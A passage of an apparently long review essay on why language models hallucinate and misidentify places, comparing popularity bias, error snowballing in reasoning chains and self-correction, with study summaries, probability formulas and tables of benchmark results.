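They found one component that was active almost only on known names and another that was active almost only on unknown ones, across all four types. The first responds to "San Francisco", the second to the made-up city "Anthon". Each corresponds to a direction d in the space of the model's internal states, so the experimenters could strengthen it while the model was running:

new state = old state + α × d

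where α sets the strength. Strengthening the "unknown" component made the smallest Gemma model refuse almost every question, even one about a well-known player. Strengthening the "known" component reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example the model went from refusing to answer about a made-up player to inventing facts about him. The components therefore help to cause the behaviour and don't merely accompany it. The effects were weaker in the larger models.

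Familiarity with a name is not the same as knowing the answer. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested this in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, using athletes, cities, writers and musicians. For each type there were 42 famous names, 42 obscure real ones and 42 inventions. One of the measures was how concentrated a layer's activity is just before the model answers:

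concentration = Σᵢ sᵢ², where sᵢ = aᵢ² / Σⱼ aⱼ²

Here aᵢ is the activity of neuron i, and sᵢ is its share of the total. This measure or a closely related one separated famous names from invented ones with a score of 0.95 or higher, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It separated famous athletes from obscure real ones equally well.

Yet the smallest model gave fully correct answers about none of the 42 famous athletes, and the largest did so for 19. Under a more lenient standard, the counts were 6 and 33. In 2,520 answers about athletes, most of them obscure or invented, the models refused only twice and hedged once.

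Brzezinka also cites circuit-tracing work from 2025, which found "known answer" components that produce hallucinations when they misfire. In one case, a model recognised the name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and credited him with a famous paper he did not write. When the experimenters suppressed those components strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

A name shared by a famous place and an obscure one could cause the same misfire. "Paris" is familiar whichever Paris the writer means, so the name could switch off the model's tendency to decline and lead it to recall facts about the French capital. In models of this kind, the activity at each token depends only on the text up to that point, so a clue that follows the name cannot change the signal at the name itself, though later tokens can still override it. The experiments make this misfire plausible, but none of them tested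 two places with the same name.

### Clues that should have won

The main objection is that a prior explains a model's first guess better than it explains why the model keeps that guess. If a model knows both towns and combines fame with evidence as the formula describes, enough clues will overcome any prior. For Paris, Texas, two independent clues that each favor Texas by 20 to 1 are enough. A model that reads a county, a highway and a local newspaper's name and still answers "France" must be giving those clues too little weight, and fame alone doesn't explain that. Fame also doesn't explain why a model would name a place that doesn't exist, such as "The Hague, Nebraska".

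Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer a proof that the more frequent candidate can win against the evidence. In simplified form, it states that

P(wrong answer) / P(right answer) ≳ prior of wrong / prior of right

when the model is at least as confident in the wrong answer, once it follows that path, as it would be in the right one. But the proof assumes that, once the question has named two candidates, the rest of the text doesn't change the odds between them. That is the very thing that needs explaining. The paper describes this as a special case and notes that stronger evidence can reverse the result.

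In a more informative experiment, Hu, Tong and colleagues asked models 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both people and adds one fact that rules one of them out. The models also answered separate questions about that fact for each person. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with little thinking, answered both correctly for 76% of the pairs but chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those. When the prompt included both people's profiles, it made almost no errors. The model had the facts but often failed to apply them when it had to recall and compare them at the same time.

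Fame did not account for these failures. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of the questions, and all eight model settings made errors less often on those questions. GPT-5.2 with high thinking, for example, was wrong 8.2% of the time when the wrong candidate was more famous and 13.5% of the time otherwise. One likely reason is that models know more about famous people and so can rule them out more easily, which would also explain why famous wrong options did so little harm in PopMCQ. Models could still have a tendency to favour famous candidates that this advantage hides.

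However, *Popular but Wrong* (2025) reports that between 40% and 70% of models' wrong answers to open questions were more popular than the right answer. It is hard to tell whether that is high without knowing how often a random wrong answer would be more popular. This baseline matters for the scientist questions, where the more famous candidate was wrong 61% of the time because of how the questions were constructed.

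Hu, Tong and colleagues propose that models favour the best-known candidate because of specific associations, such as the one between special relativity and Einstein, which can override a statement that the person did *not* formulate the theory. If the same is true of places, a model reading about the Eiffel Tower replica in Paris, Texas, could take "Eiffel Tower" as evidence for Paris, France, because it associates the two so strongly, even though the clue should be neutral or favour Texas.

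Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, traced something similar inside a model with 0.6 billion parameters. When the prompt used "bank" together with "river", the words most compatible with the model's internal state were about rivers in the earlier layers and about finance in later ones, and the model gave the financial answer. This is one example from a very small model, but the displacement happened after the context had had an effect, which a simple failure of recall would not predict.

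The idea that reasoning only inherits the error also fits some models much better than others. With more thinking, Claude's error rate on all the scientist questions fell from 23.9% to 6.2%. DeepSeek's reasoning model erred on 10.6%, compared with 37.2% for its ordinary chat model. GPT-5.2 improved only from 11.8% to 10.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got slightly worse, from 2.5% to 3.2%. Gemini had helped to write the questions, so its low error rates may make it look more accurate than it is.

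## The view that each step builds on the one before, so an early error grows

Popularity bias concerns where a wrong candidate comes from. The snowballing view concerns what happens afterwards, and it applies whether the first error came from a famous name, a misread shirt or a random draw. Because a model's own text becomes input for its later steps, a chain that contains "this is Enfield in London" makes further statements that suit London more probable. Put formally, the claim is that

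P(error at this step | an earlier error) > P(error at this step | no earlier error)

If this view is right, models should make mistakes in the middle of a chain that they would not make if asked the same question afresh. They should also become more confident at points where the evidence has not become stronger. Further reasoning can make an early error worse on this view, whereas under popularity bias it only fails to help.

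### Mistakes that ChatGPT and GPT-4 could recognise

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) named the effect in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions and tested them on the 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Questions in the first set asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime, and the correct answer was always yes. Those in the second asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and those in the third listed 12 flights among 14 cities and asked whether a series of them led from one city to another. The correct answer in both of these sets was always no. To support a wrong answer, a model had to give a specific falsehood, such as a factor, a senator or a flight, which the researchers could check.

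The models nearly always wrote "Yes" or "No" first and explained afterwards. ChatGPT was wrong 60% of the time and GPT-4 83%. Asked whether 9,677 is prime, GPT-4 answered no and gave the factorisation 13 × 745, which equals 9,685. In a separate session, it answered that 13 does not divide 9,677. When the researchers showed the models their other false claims in separate sessions, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own as false and GPT-4 identified 87%.

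Missing knowledge can't easily explain why a model makes a claim that it rejects a moment later. But the two percentages are rough. They average over very different tasks, and ChatGPT rejected 97% of its invented flights but only 37% of its invented factors. The right reply to a false claim was also "No" almost every time, so a model that tended to say no would have seemed to know the claims were false. The paper doesn't report a test on a matching set of true claims, which would have revealed that tendency.

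Zhang and colleagues attribute the first error to the answer format. Testing whether a number is prime or tracing a route takes several steps in sequence, and a model that answers in its first word can't do those steps beforehand. The researchers therefore repeated the test with "Let's think step by step" added to each question.

| Task | ChatGPT wrong, direct | ChatGPT wrong, step by step | GPT-4 wrong, direct | GPT-4 wrong, step by step |
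|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 82.0% | 27.8% | 88.4% | 4.2% |
| Primes | 67.8% | 0.4% | 74.8% | 7.4% |
| Senators | 30.6% | 0% | 87.0% | 0% |

The prompt removed most of the errors, but those that remained were of the same kind. GPT-4 still gave 58 wrong answers, and 55 of them contained a false claim that it could recognize as false when asked about it separately. ChatGPT gave 141 wrong answers, and 123 contained such a claim. In one flight problem, ChatGPT wrote that a city had three outgoing flights when it had two, then based its route on the nonexistent flight.

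The founding experiment supports the view less than it is reputed to. Its high error rates come from explanations given after an answer, not from reasoning that led to one. In the version that resembles a modern chain of thought, snowballing was rare, although it accounted for most of the remaining errors.

### The arithmetic of long chains

A simple calculation makes long chains look hopeless. If each step is right with probability p, then

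P(all n steps are right) = pⁿ

At 97% accuracy per step, 20 steps are all correct 0.97²⁰ = 54% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to ask how many steps a model can take before its chance of a clean run falls to s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With s, the chance of completing the whole chain without error, set at one half, a model that is 97% accurate per step can complete about 23 steps, one that is 99% accurate about 69, and one that is 99.9% accurate about 693. So the same formula that makes errors look fatal also implies that small gains in accuracy allow much longer chains. In 2025, GPT-5 could do 2,176 simple lookups and additions in one answer and get at least 80% of the totals right. If no errors were corrected along the way, that would require about 99.99% accuracy per step.

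As Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, the formula assumes that each step has the same chance of being right, independently of the others, and that the model never repairs a mistake. The researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 debate, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Yu and colleagues treat the build-up of unchecked claims as a hypothesis and use the independent-error calculation only as an illustration.

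This arithmetic treats errors as independent, meaning an early error doesn't make a later one more likely, so it isn't evidence of snowballing, though people often cite it as such. Snowballing doesn't necessarily lower the 54% either. If 97% is the accuracy of a step that follows only correct steps, the figure stays the same however badly the model does after its first mistake. If 97% is instead an average over all steps, snowballing concentrates the errors in fewer chains, and more than 54% of chains are error-free. Snowballing does change how wrong the other chains become.

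### Confidence without new evidence

A chain can also become more confident without a single false statement after the first guess. Suppose an article is about Enfield in Connecticut, but a model starts out favouring London by 2 to 1. The article goes on to mention a library, a church and a bus route. Both places have all of these, so each clue is equally likely under either candidate and the odds should stay at 2 to 1. A model that is already writing about London may note that Enfield in London has a library and count this in London's favour. If it reads each of the three clues as 2 to 1 for London, then

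odds of London over Connecticut = 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16

The model's confidence in London has risen from 67% to 94% without any evidence, because the model checked whether each clue fits London but not whether it fits Connecticut equally well.

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, describe a real chain that resembles this. They gave 14 reasoning models factual questions without access to search and varied how long the models reasoned. On one question, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b declined to answer after a short chain. In a longer chain, it went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", inventing supporting details along the way, and gave a wrong answer. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the model's share of wrong answers rose by about 25 percentage points with longer reasoning, and 95% of the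 new errors were on questions it had declined to answer with shorter reasoning.

Zhao and colleagues also explain why longer reasoning could not have supplied the missing fact. Nobody can deduce an arbitrary date from the wording of a question. A model without tools has only what it learned in training, and writing more text can at best help it retrieve that.

Another of Zhao and colleagues' findings is weaker evidence of confirmation bias than they take it to be. In gpt-oss-20b's longest chains on SimpleQA, the eventual wrong answer first appeared 17% of the way through, compared with 46% in its shortest. But the longest chains were more than eight times as long as the shortest, so the wrong answer probably appeared after more text in them. Two of the 14 models gave fewer wrong answers when they reasoned for longer, mostly because they declined to answer more often.

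### Whether errors cause more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested the central claim directly. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and had them keep a running total as the words arrived one per turn. They rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only the latest addition, so a model that added correctly to a wrong total still got credit.

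Accuracy fell as the share of earlier errors rose. The largest models, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when all the earlier answers were correct, so length alone does not explain the drop. Neither larger size nor a prompt to check the previous total solved the problem. This experiment is the best evidence for the view, because the researchers varied only the earlier errors.

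The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with thinking switched on, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues read the chains and found that these models did not refer back to their earlier answers. The software had also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns. The result therefore shows that a reasoning model can ignore errors from previous turns, but not what happens when the error is a few paragraphs earlier in the same chain, where a wrong town usually appears.

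An error can also persist without growing. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, process a long series of records and number each one. Without interference, the model never miscounted in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to the count in one of the model's answers. In all 20 runs, the count was still exactly 10 too high about 16 to 20 steps later. When a reminder of the true count preceded each later message, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps. The model relied on its own last number, which works only while that number is correct. *MedBench v5* (2026), a test of medical models, similarly found that withholding or delaying evidence had little effect on how often unsupported claims first appeared, but made models more likely to keep them and reuse them in later diagnoses.

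Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, used long factual answers to estimate how much more likely an unsupported claim is after another unsupported claim than after a supported one. The ratio was 1.08 in the smallest Qwen3 model and 1.71 in a model with 8 billion parameters. The subtitle's claim that hallucinations snowball faster in bigger models is true of this ratio, which rises because the bigger model makes far fewer errors after a supported claim (29% instead of 74%). Multiplying these rates by the ratios gives an error rate after an unsupported claim of about 50% for the bigger model and 80% for the small one, so the bigger model is more reliable in both situations.

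The ratio may also reflect how difficult the subject matter is. A model with little information about someone's early life will get several claims about it wrong in a row, even if no claim affects the next. Chakrabarti limited the comparison to answers that contained both kinds of claim, which helps, but one answer can still have easy and hard parts. The study did not examine reasoning chains.

In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) came closest to repeating the 2023 test inside such chains. They ran two small Qwen3 models, one a reasoning model, on 2,500 mathematics problems. When an answer was wrong, a larger model located the faulty step and, if the fault was factual, rewrote it as a separate question. In nearly 70% of the cases with a hallucination, the small model then answered correctly. This is consistent with the surrounding chain causing the error, but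 models' answers also vary between attempts, and a clearly worded question is easier than a step buried in a long solution. Having the model redo the same step within the same chain would have shown how much of the 70% was due to chance.

None of these 2026 studies repeats the original test on a leading model of that year, and none uses places.

### Invented constraints in graph colouring

Reasoning models sometimes add a premise of their own and reason from it. Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, gave such models graph-colouring problems. Each problem had a set of numbered points, some of them joined by lines called edges. The model had to give each point one of a few colours so that no edge joined two points of the same colour, or say that this was impossible. The prompt listed every edge. In a second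 version, the points were people, the edges were friendships and the colours were shirts for a party.

With eight points and four colours, most errors came from the model declaring a solvable problem impossible. Often, the model had treated two points as connected in its chain when the prompt listed no such edge, and the extra edge ruled out every solution. DeepSeek-R1 wrongly declared 39 of the numbered problems impossible, and in 33 of these cases its answer would have been right if the edges it invented had existed. For Grok 3 Mini on its low setting, the same was true of only 17 out of 143, so invented edges explain most of these failures in some models and few in others.

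A written chain may not show what determined the answer, so Heyman and Zylberberg added a test that did not depend on reading it. The edge that models invented most often joined the two highest-numbered points, 6 and 7 (George and Heather in the party version). The researchers built solvable problems that lacked this edge and would become impossible with it. Error rates rose for almost every model, as expected if the invented edge causes the failure.

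This is strong evidence that models reuse unsupported premises. The true list was in the prompt throughout, just as the number plate was in the Valencia photograph. It is weaker evidence that errors grow, because one false edge is enough to make a problem impossible. Many chains contained an invented edge and still reached the right answer, sometimes because the model identified the mistake. The strongest settings of o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini made no errors on the numbered eight-point problems. On problems with 12 points and six colours, they failed a few percent of the time, again mostly by labelling solvable problems impossible.

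### False descriptions of pictures

For photographs, the equivalent of an invented edge is a false description that stays in the conversation. Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models* with 4,973 questions about pictures. They asked each question twice, once on its own and once after a description that contained a relevant falsehood. ChatGPT had written the description, but the conversation presented it as the model's own earlier reply. The model had the picture both times.

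When the researchers asked for a short answer, every open model lost at least 31 percentage points of accuracy. LLaVA-1.5, a widely used one, fell from 71% to 15%. It gave the planted falsehood for 78% of the questions it had answered correctly when they were asked alone. OpenAI's GPT-4V fell only from 60% to 52%, and some of its replies corrected the description. In a smaller trial, the researchers used descriptions that the models had written themselves. More than 59% of the answers that had been correct when the questions were asked alone changed to match the model's earlier error, so the effect does not depend on planted falsehoods.

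*MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six turns and newer models. The third question contains a false assumption about the picture, the fourth refers back to that assumption, and the fifth asks the model to reason from it. The sixth tells the model to look closely at the picture again.

| Model | Correct, turn 1 | Correct, turn 5 | Correct, turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
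| Kimi K2.5 | 65% | 65% | 76% |
| Seed-1.6 | 66% | 63% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 49% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 11% | 74% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60% | 9% | 69% |

Susceptibility varies widely between models of similar skill, so generating text one token at a time does not make snowballing unavoidable. The recovery in the last turn suggests that the models could still use the picture and had been following the conversation instead. Scores are hard to compare between turns because each turn asks a different question. GPT-5 had already dropped to 39% at turn 2, before any false premise appeared. The false premise also comes from the user, so a low score may reflect deference to the user more than attachment to an earlier answer.

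### Errors that pass from model to model

Many systems now divide work among several models, each of which receives only the previous one's text. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built such a pipeline for questions about company accounts. A "researcher" extracts figures from official filings, an "analyst" calculates with them, a "writer" turns the results into prose, and a "reviewer" checks the prose for consistency without access to the filings. Singh and Pawar altered 346 numbers after the first stage. If Boeing's costs are entered as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion, for example, the analyst can derive a growth rate from the wrong figure, and the writer can attribute it to supply-chain trouble. The reviewer then receives a coherent report. A place name can be lost in the same way if one model rewrites "Enfield" as "north London" and passes on only the new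 wording.

Singh and Pawar then added an automatic check after each of the first three stages to compare numbers with the source. They report that an error has a 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% chance of passing the first, second and third checks undetected, and conclude that an error becomes almost impossible to catch once it is in prose.

The rise is partly due to how the errors were counted. Each percentage is a share of all 346 errors, but the pipeline corrected errors as it went, so later checks had fewer to find. About 97% of the errors were present at the first check, 70% at the second and 25% at the third. Dividing by these shares gives escape rates of roughly 22%, 26% and 57%. Errors are still harder to spot in prose than in a table of figures, but the difference is much smaller than in the published numbers.

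Singh and Pawar also multiply their three probabilities, again assuming independence, to predict that 10.6% of errors survive. Actually, 23.1% of the errors got past all three checks, because an error that got past the first usually got past the others too.

Without any checks, 60.7% of the altered numbers reached the final report. This measures how often an error persists, not how much it grows, because it doesn't count the false conclusions drawn from the altered numbers. With checks after every stage, only 16.2% reached the report, compared with 58.4% with a single check at the end. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of checks matters more than the method. But their final check could only flag errors, while the earlier checks passed corrections on to the next model. A final check that could send the report back for correction would have been a fairer comparison.

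## The view that further reasoning corrects more errors than it adds

A model that has written "this is Enfield in London" still has the article in its input. If the article names a county or highway that fits only Connecticut, each new step gives the model another chance to use that clue and correct its mistake. Supporters of further reasoning think that, over the whole chain, more wrong answers become right than right answers become wrong. They can accept that chains contain false statements and that models sometimes defend them.

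If further reasoning corrects more errors than it adds, the same model should be more accurate with reasoning on than off, and chains that reach the right answer should often include a wrong candidate that the model considered and dropped. The gain should be largest when the model can check a candidate against the input or its stored knowledge.

### How a chain can correct itself

Suppose the story about the school in Enfield also mentions a town manager, and the model first assumes this Enfield is in London. A few steps later, it recalls that many New England towns employ a town manager and London boroughs do not, which contradicts that assumption. It goes back to the assumption, lists the other Enfields and compares them. The Enfields in Connecticut and New Hampshire both fit the mention of a town manager, and Greenwich Time favours Connecticut.

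This can fail at any point. The model may not recall what a town manager is, in which case it won't find the contradiction. It may find the contradiction but explain it away as loose wording. It may also not go back far enough, and just look for another part of London. Grok did something similar with the flood in Valencia, when it compared two Venices without reconsidering whether the picture showed a Venice at all.

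Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, review research on these habits. Some studies found that models that already check their work and backtrack gain more from reinforcement learning. Other researchers mapped chains as trees of attempted steps and found that reasoning models did better mainly because they tried more varied routes, rather than because they got each step right more often, which fits the view well. But another study in the review found that reflection during an answer was mostly confirmatory and rarely changed the outcome, so a chain full of phrases like "wait, let me check" may contain very few corrections.

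### False coordinates for Bangkok

In 2025 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 played five rounds of GeoGuessr, a game in which players locate Street View images, against Sam Patterson, a highly ranked player. The model got all five countries right and twice guessed within a few hundred metres of the correct location, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player*. Patterson also put false GPS coordinates into the image files and reminded o3 to read them. Willison's *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* quotes the model's reply about one picture whose coordinates pointed to suburban Bangkok. o3 described that location as "obviously nowhere near the Andean coffee-zone scene in the photo" and attributed the mismatch to spoofed or outdated metadata.

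GPS tags are usually much better evidence of location than vegetation, so rejecting them required more than following the strongest-looking clue. Grok did no more than that when it relied on the shirt.

The test is limited evidence of self-correction, though. The false claim came from the file, not from the model's own chain, and Bangkok is almost on the opposite side of the world from the Andes. Two towns called Enfield would be much harder to tell apart. The answer would also have been the same if o3 had settled on the Andes before it read the tags and simply kept its first guess. A second test could check for this by pairing true coordinates with a scene that resembles another continent, since a model that sticks to its first guess would reject those coordinates too.

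### Adding repair to the arithmetic

The calculation for long chains assumed that a model never repairs a mistake. Suppose instead that each step has a chance e of turning a right answer wrong and a chance r of turning a wrong answer right. If w is the chance that the current answer is wrong, then after one more step

new w = w × (1 − r) + (1 − w) × e

A chain that starts out right is wrong after n steps with probability

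w = e / (e + r) × [1 − (1 − e − r)ⁿ]

If each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error and a 10% chance of repairing an existing one, about 22% of chains are wrong after 20 steps, compared with 46% without repair. With repair, 46% of chains still go wrong at some point, but about half of those have recovered by the end.

The table keeps the 3% chance of error and varies the repair rate.

| Chance of repair per step | Wrong after 20 steps, starting right | Wrong after 20 steps, starting wrong | Wrong in the long run |
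|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 42% | 86% | 75% |
| 3% | 35% | 65% | 50% |
| 10% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| 30% | 9% | 9% | 9% |

So the dispute is largely about the size of the repair rate, r. If the model never repairs its errors, a long enough chain always ends up wrong. Otherwise, the error rate settles at e / (e + r). Further reasoning helps if the model's first answers are wrong more often than that, and hurts if they are wrong less often, so the same two rates can make reasoning look useful on hard questions and harmful on easy ones. With 10% repair, for example, 20 steps of reasoning reduce an initial error rate of 60% to about 25%, but raise one of 10% to 22%.

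A 10% repair rate would also leave many examples of snowballing for a reader to find, because the average error would last ten steps. The snowballing view adds that the repair rate r may not be constant. If each sentence about London makes the next one more likely to fit London, an old error should be harder to repair than a new one.

The rate must also depend on what evidence the model can check. The experiments on longer reasoning without search suggested that the wording of a question can't help a model correct a date it never learned. Further reasoning is more likely to help with a town in a news article, because the article often contains the clue that shows which town is meant.

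### Reasoning on and off in the same model

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, switched reasoning on and off in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, so that both conditions drew on the same stored knowledge. They used two sets of 1,000 factual questions, nearly all of which need only one fact, and did not allow search. For each question they sampled up to 100 answers and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If the attempts are independent and each is right with probability p, then

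pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Reasoning raised the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts for every model on both sets, and the gain was often larger at high k. With reasoning, the models evidently reached answers that they seldom produced by repeated guessing without it. The accuracy of the first answer, which is all that someone who asks a chatbot once will see, also improved. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it rose from 20.6% to 27.9% on one set and from 45.7% to 56.9% on the other.

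Much of that gain came without any correction of errors. Gekhman and colleagues replaced each chain with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, then had the model answer. Accuracy was 26.2% and 55.4%, so filler produced more than three-quarters of the improvement in single answers. Writing the sentence only once helped less, which suggests that the model uses the extra computation itself. More filler helped only up to a point, and on one set recall declined beyond about 2,000 tokens. Over repeated attempts, filler never fully matched real reasoning.

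The rest of the gain seems to come from recalling related facts. The researchers extracted the facts from each chain, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning off. The model did better with these facts than with filler of similar length. Without reasoning, it gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal, but listing the first nine kings led it to the right one. Recalling the county, the river and the neighbouring towns might help in the same way with a little-known Enfield.

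However, recalled facts can be false. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check the facts in its own chains, this time with web search. They then compared chains whose facts were all correct with chains with at least one wrong fact.

| Question set | Right answers after only correct facts | Right answers after a wrong fact |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

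This is consistent with snowballing, but hard questions could also produce both kinds of error. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared chains for the same question, plotting accuracy after a wrong fact against accuracy after correct facts. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, whereas the slope should be one if wrong facts had no effect. This evidence is also uncertain, because some of the points rest on as few as ten chains of one kind, and random error in the horizontal values flattens a fitted line even when there is no real effect.

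Their selection experiment gives a better idea of the size of the effect. Accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified was 30.2% when they kept only chains that recalled facts, and 31.3% when they kept only chains whose facts were all correct. On EntityQuestions, it rose from 58.4% to 59.8%. These gains of about a point are much smaller than the gaps in the table, so question difficulty probably explains most of those gaps. Yu and colleagues make a related objection that the researchers observed the wrong facts rather than planting them. A false fact may still sometimes ruin a chain, but reasoning improved accuracy overall on these questions.

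*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) examined which errors reasoning can repair, testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could supply it when shown the passage that leads up to it, and as known only if the model could also answer four separate questions about it. In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not otherwise known, but only 5–20% of those that were not stored. The gains were larger for rare facts than for popular ones, which would reduce popularity bias.

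If a chain had 20 steps, recovering 40–65% of such errors would require a repair rate of roughly 2.5–5% per step, and recovering 5–20% would require about 0.3–1%. This estimate is rough because real chains vary in length and recalling a fact is not quite the same as repairing a step, but it suggests that 10% is optimistic for facts the model must recall from memory. The five categories that Calderon and colleagues use also leave out facts that the model can recall without thinking but not with it, so their recovery figures include the facts gained through reasoning but not those lost.

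### Errors per question and errors per answer

A model can give more wrong answers even as a smaller share of its answers are wrong. This happened with the small model in *The Character of Confabulation*, which stopped refusing trivia questions once its reasoning was on. If every answer that was not right counts as wrong, errors rose from 28% to 83% of questions, while the share of its answers that were wrong fell slightly, from 90% to 83%. The change is clearly worse for a user who would act on any confident reply, but it doesn't show that reasoning turned right answers into wrong ones, because accuracy also rose.

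That model has only 1.5 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on reasoning chains from a larger model. Answering without a chain was therefore unlike its training, which may explain some of the refusals.

The same distinction changes the meaning of an April 2025 result that many people took as a sign that better reasoning brought more hallucination. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini reported hallucination rates of 16% for o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini on PersonQA, the company's test of facts about public figures. o3 was also more accurate than o1, at 59% compared with 47%, and OpenAI explained that o3 made more claims overall, both right and wrong. If all these figures are shares of the questions asked, o3 made twice as many errors per question as o1 but only about 1.4 times as many per answer.

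| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, reasoning off | 3% | 28% | 69% | 90% |
| Small model, reasoning on | 17% | 83% | 0% | 83% |
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

The small model's rows come from a different test, so they can be compared only with each other. Both measures show a rise from o1 to o3, but all three OpenAI models are reasoning models that also differ in size and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

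For the current GPT-6, Claude 5 and Gemini 4 families, the closest comparison is between levels of reasoning effort, not between thinking on and off. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual recall, penalises wrong answers but not refusals:

index = 100 × (share right − share wrong)

In one set of standings, Artificial Analysis scored GPT-6 Astra at 44 with high effort and 43 with extra-high effort. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly at its maximum setting and 66% one level below. These one-point differences are rounded and could easily be noise. At least near the top of the effort range, extra effort seems to add about as many errors as it corrects, or to change few answers.

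Differences between models are larger. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Tom's Hardware, November 2026) reported that Gemini 4 Carbon led a revised version of the test with a score of 54. On that version, Fable 5.1 at maximum effort got 68% right and scored 46, which implies that it answered about 22% of questions wrong and declined or only partly answered the other 10%. Carbon led because it gave fewer wrong answers, although it was not among the three most accurate settings. The lowest of those got 66% right, so Carbon's score implies that it answered at most about 12% of questions wrong.

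The benchmark's "hallucination rate" uses yet another denominator, the questions that a model did not get right. By that measure Fable 5.1 would score about 69%, although only about a quarter of its answers were wrong. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model without reasoning, had the lowest rate in the earlier standings, at 1%. A model can score that low by declining to answer almost every question it doesn't know the answer to.

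Longer answers raise a similar problem. HalluHard, a 2026 benchmark of three-turn conversations about law, medicine, research and programming, checks the claims within each answer. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that reasoning generally reduced hallucination, but that models which reasoned more also wrote longer answers, with more claims that could be wrong. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its chat model. Web search had a much clearer effect, cutting Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate from about 60% to 30%. This result would follow from the repair model if outside evidence makes errors easier to find.

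### The training recipe

The effect of reasoning training on factual accuracy seems to depend on the training method. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and the easier TriviaQA. Some developers had used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked chains of reasoning. Others had used reinforcement learning, or both methods in turn. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

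| Training | Pairs | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 4 | +1.8 | +2.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | −2.1 | −18.5 |
| Fine-tuning only | 5 | −2.6 | −4.0 |

All four models with the full recipe improved on both sets. DeepSeek-R1, for example, got 28.5% of SimpleQA right, compared with 23.8% for DeepSeek-V3. A small MiMo model had the largest loss, falling from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA after reinforcement learning alone.

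Yao and colleagues describe the losses as increased hallucination, but they measured accuracy, which counts a refusal, a garbled reply and a confident falsehood all as wrong. They also report that models trained only by reinforcement learning tended to get stuck in repetition or to give a final answer that did not match their reasoning. Some of the losses may therefore be failures to answer properly rather than hallucinations.

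The training recipe alone does not explain the differences either. The pairs involve different developers, data and amounts of computation, and some of the reasoning models were not trained from the models they were compared with. Only Qwen3-32B was compared with itself, with thinking on and off. Its gains of 0.9 points on SimpleQA and 4.0 on TriviaQA are the best evidence here about the effect of reasoning itself. Li and Ng (2025), whose work Hu, Gu and colleagues also review, found that reinforcement learning often increased hallucination even after fine-tuning.

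Yao and colleagues describe a behaviour they call flaw repetition, in which a model makes several attempts that are worded differently but follow the same faulty idea. This shows why a long chain can have a low repair rate. A chain that proposes Enfield Town, then Enfield Chase, then Enfield Lock has tried three candidates, but all of them are in London.

### An audit of 58 sources

Yu and colleagues looked for proof of a specific trade-off, in which one change to a model improves its reasoning and makes it less reliable about facts. Their criterion was

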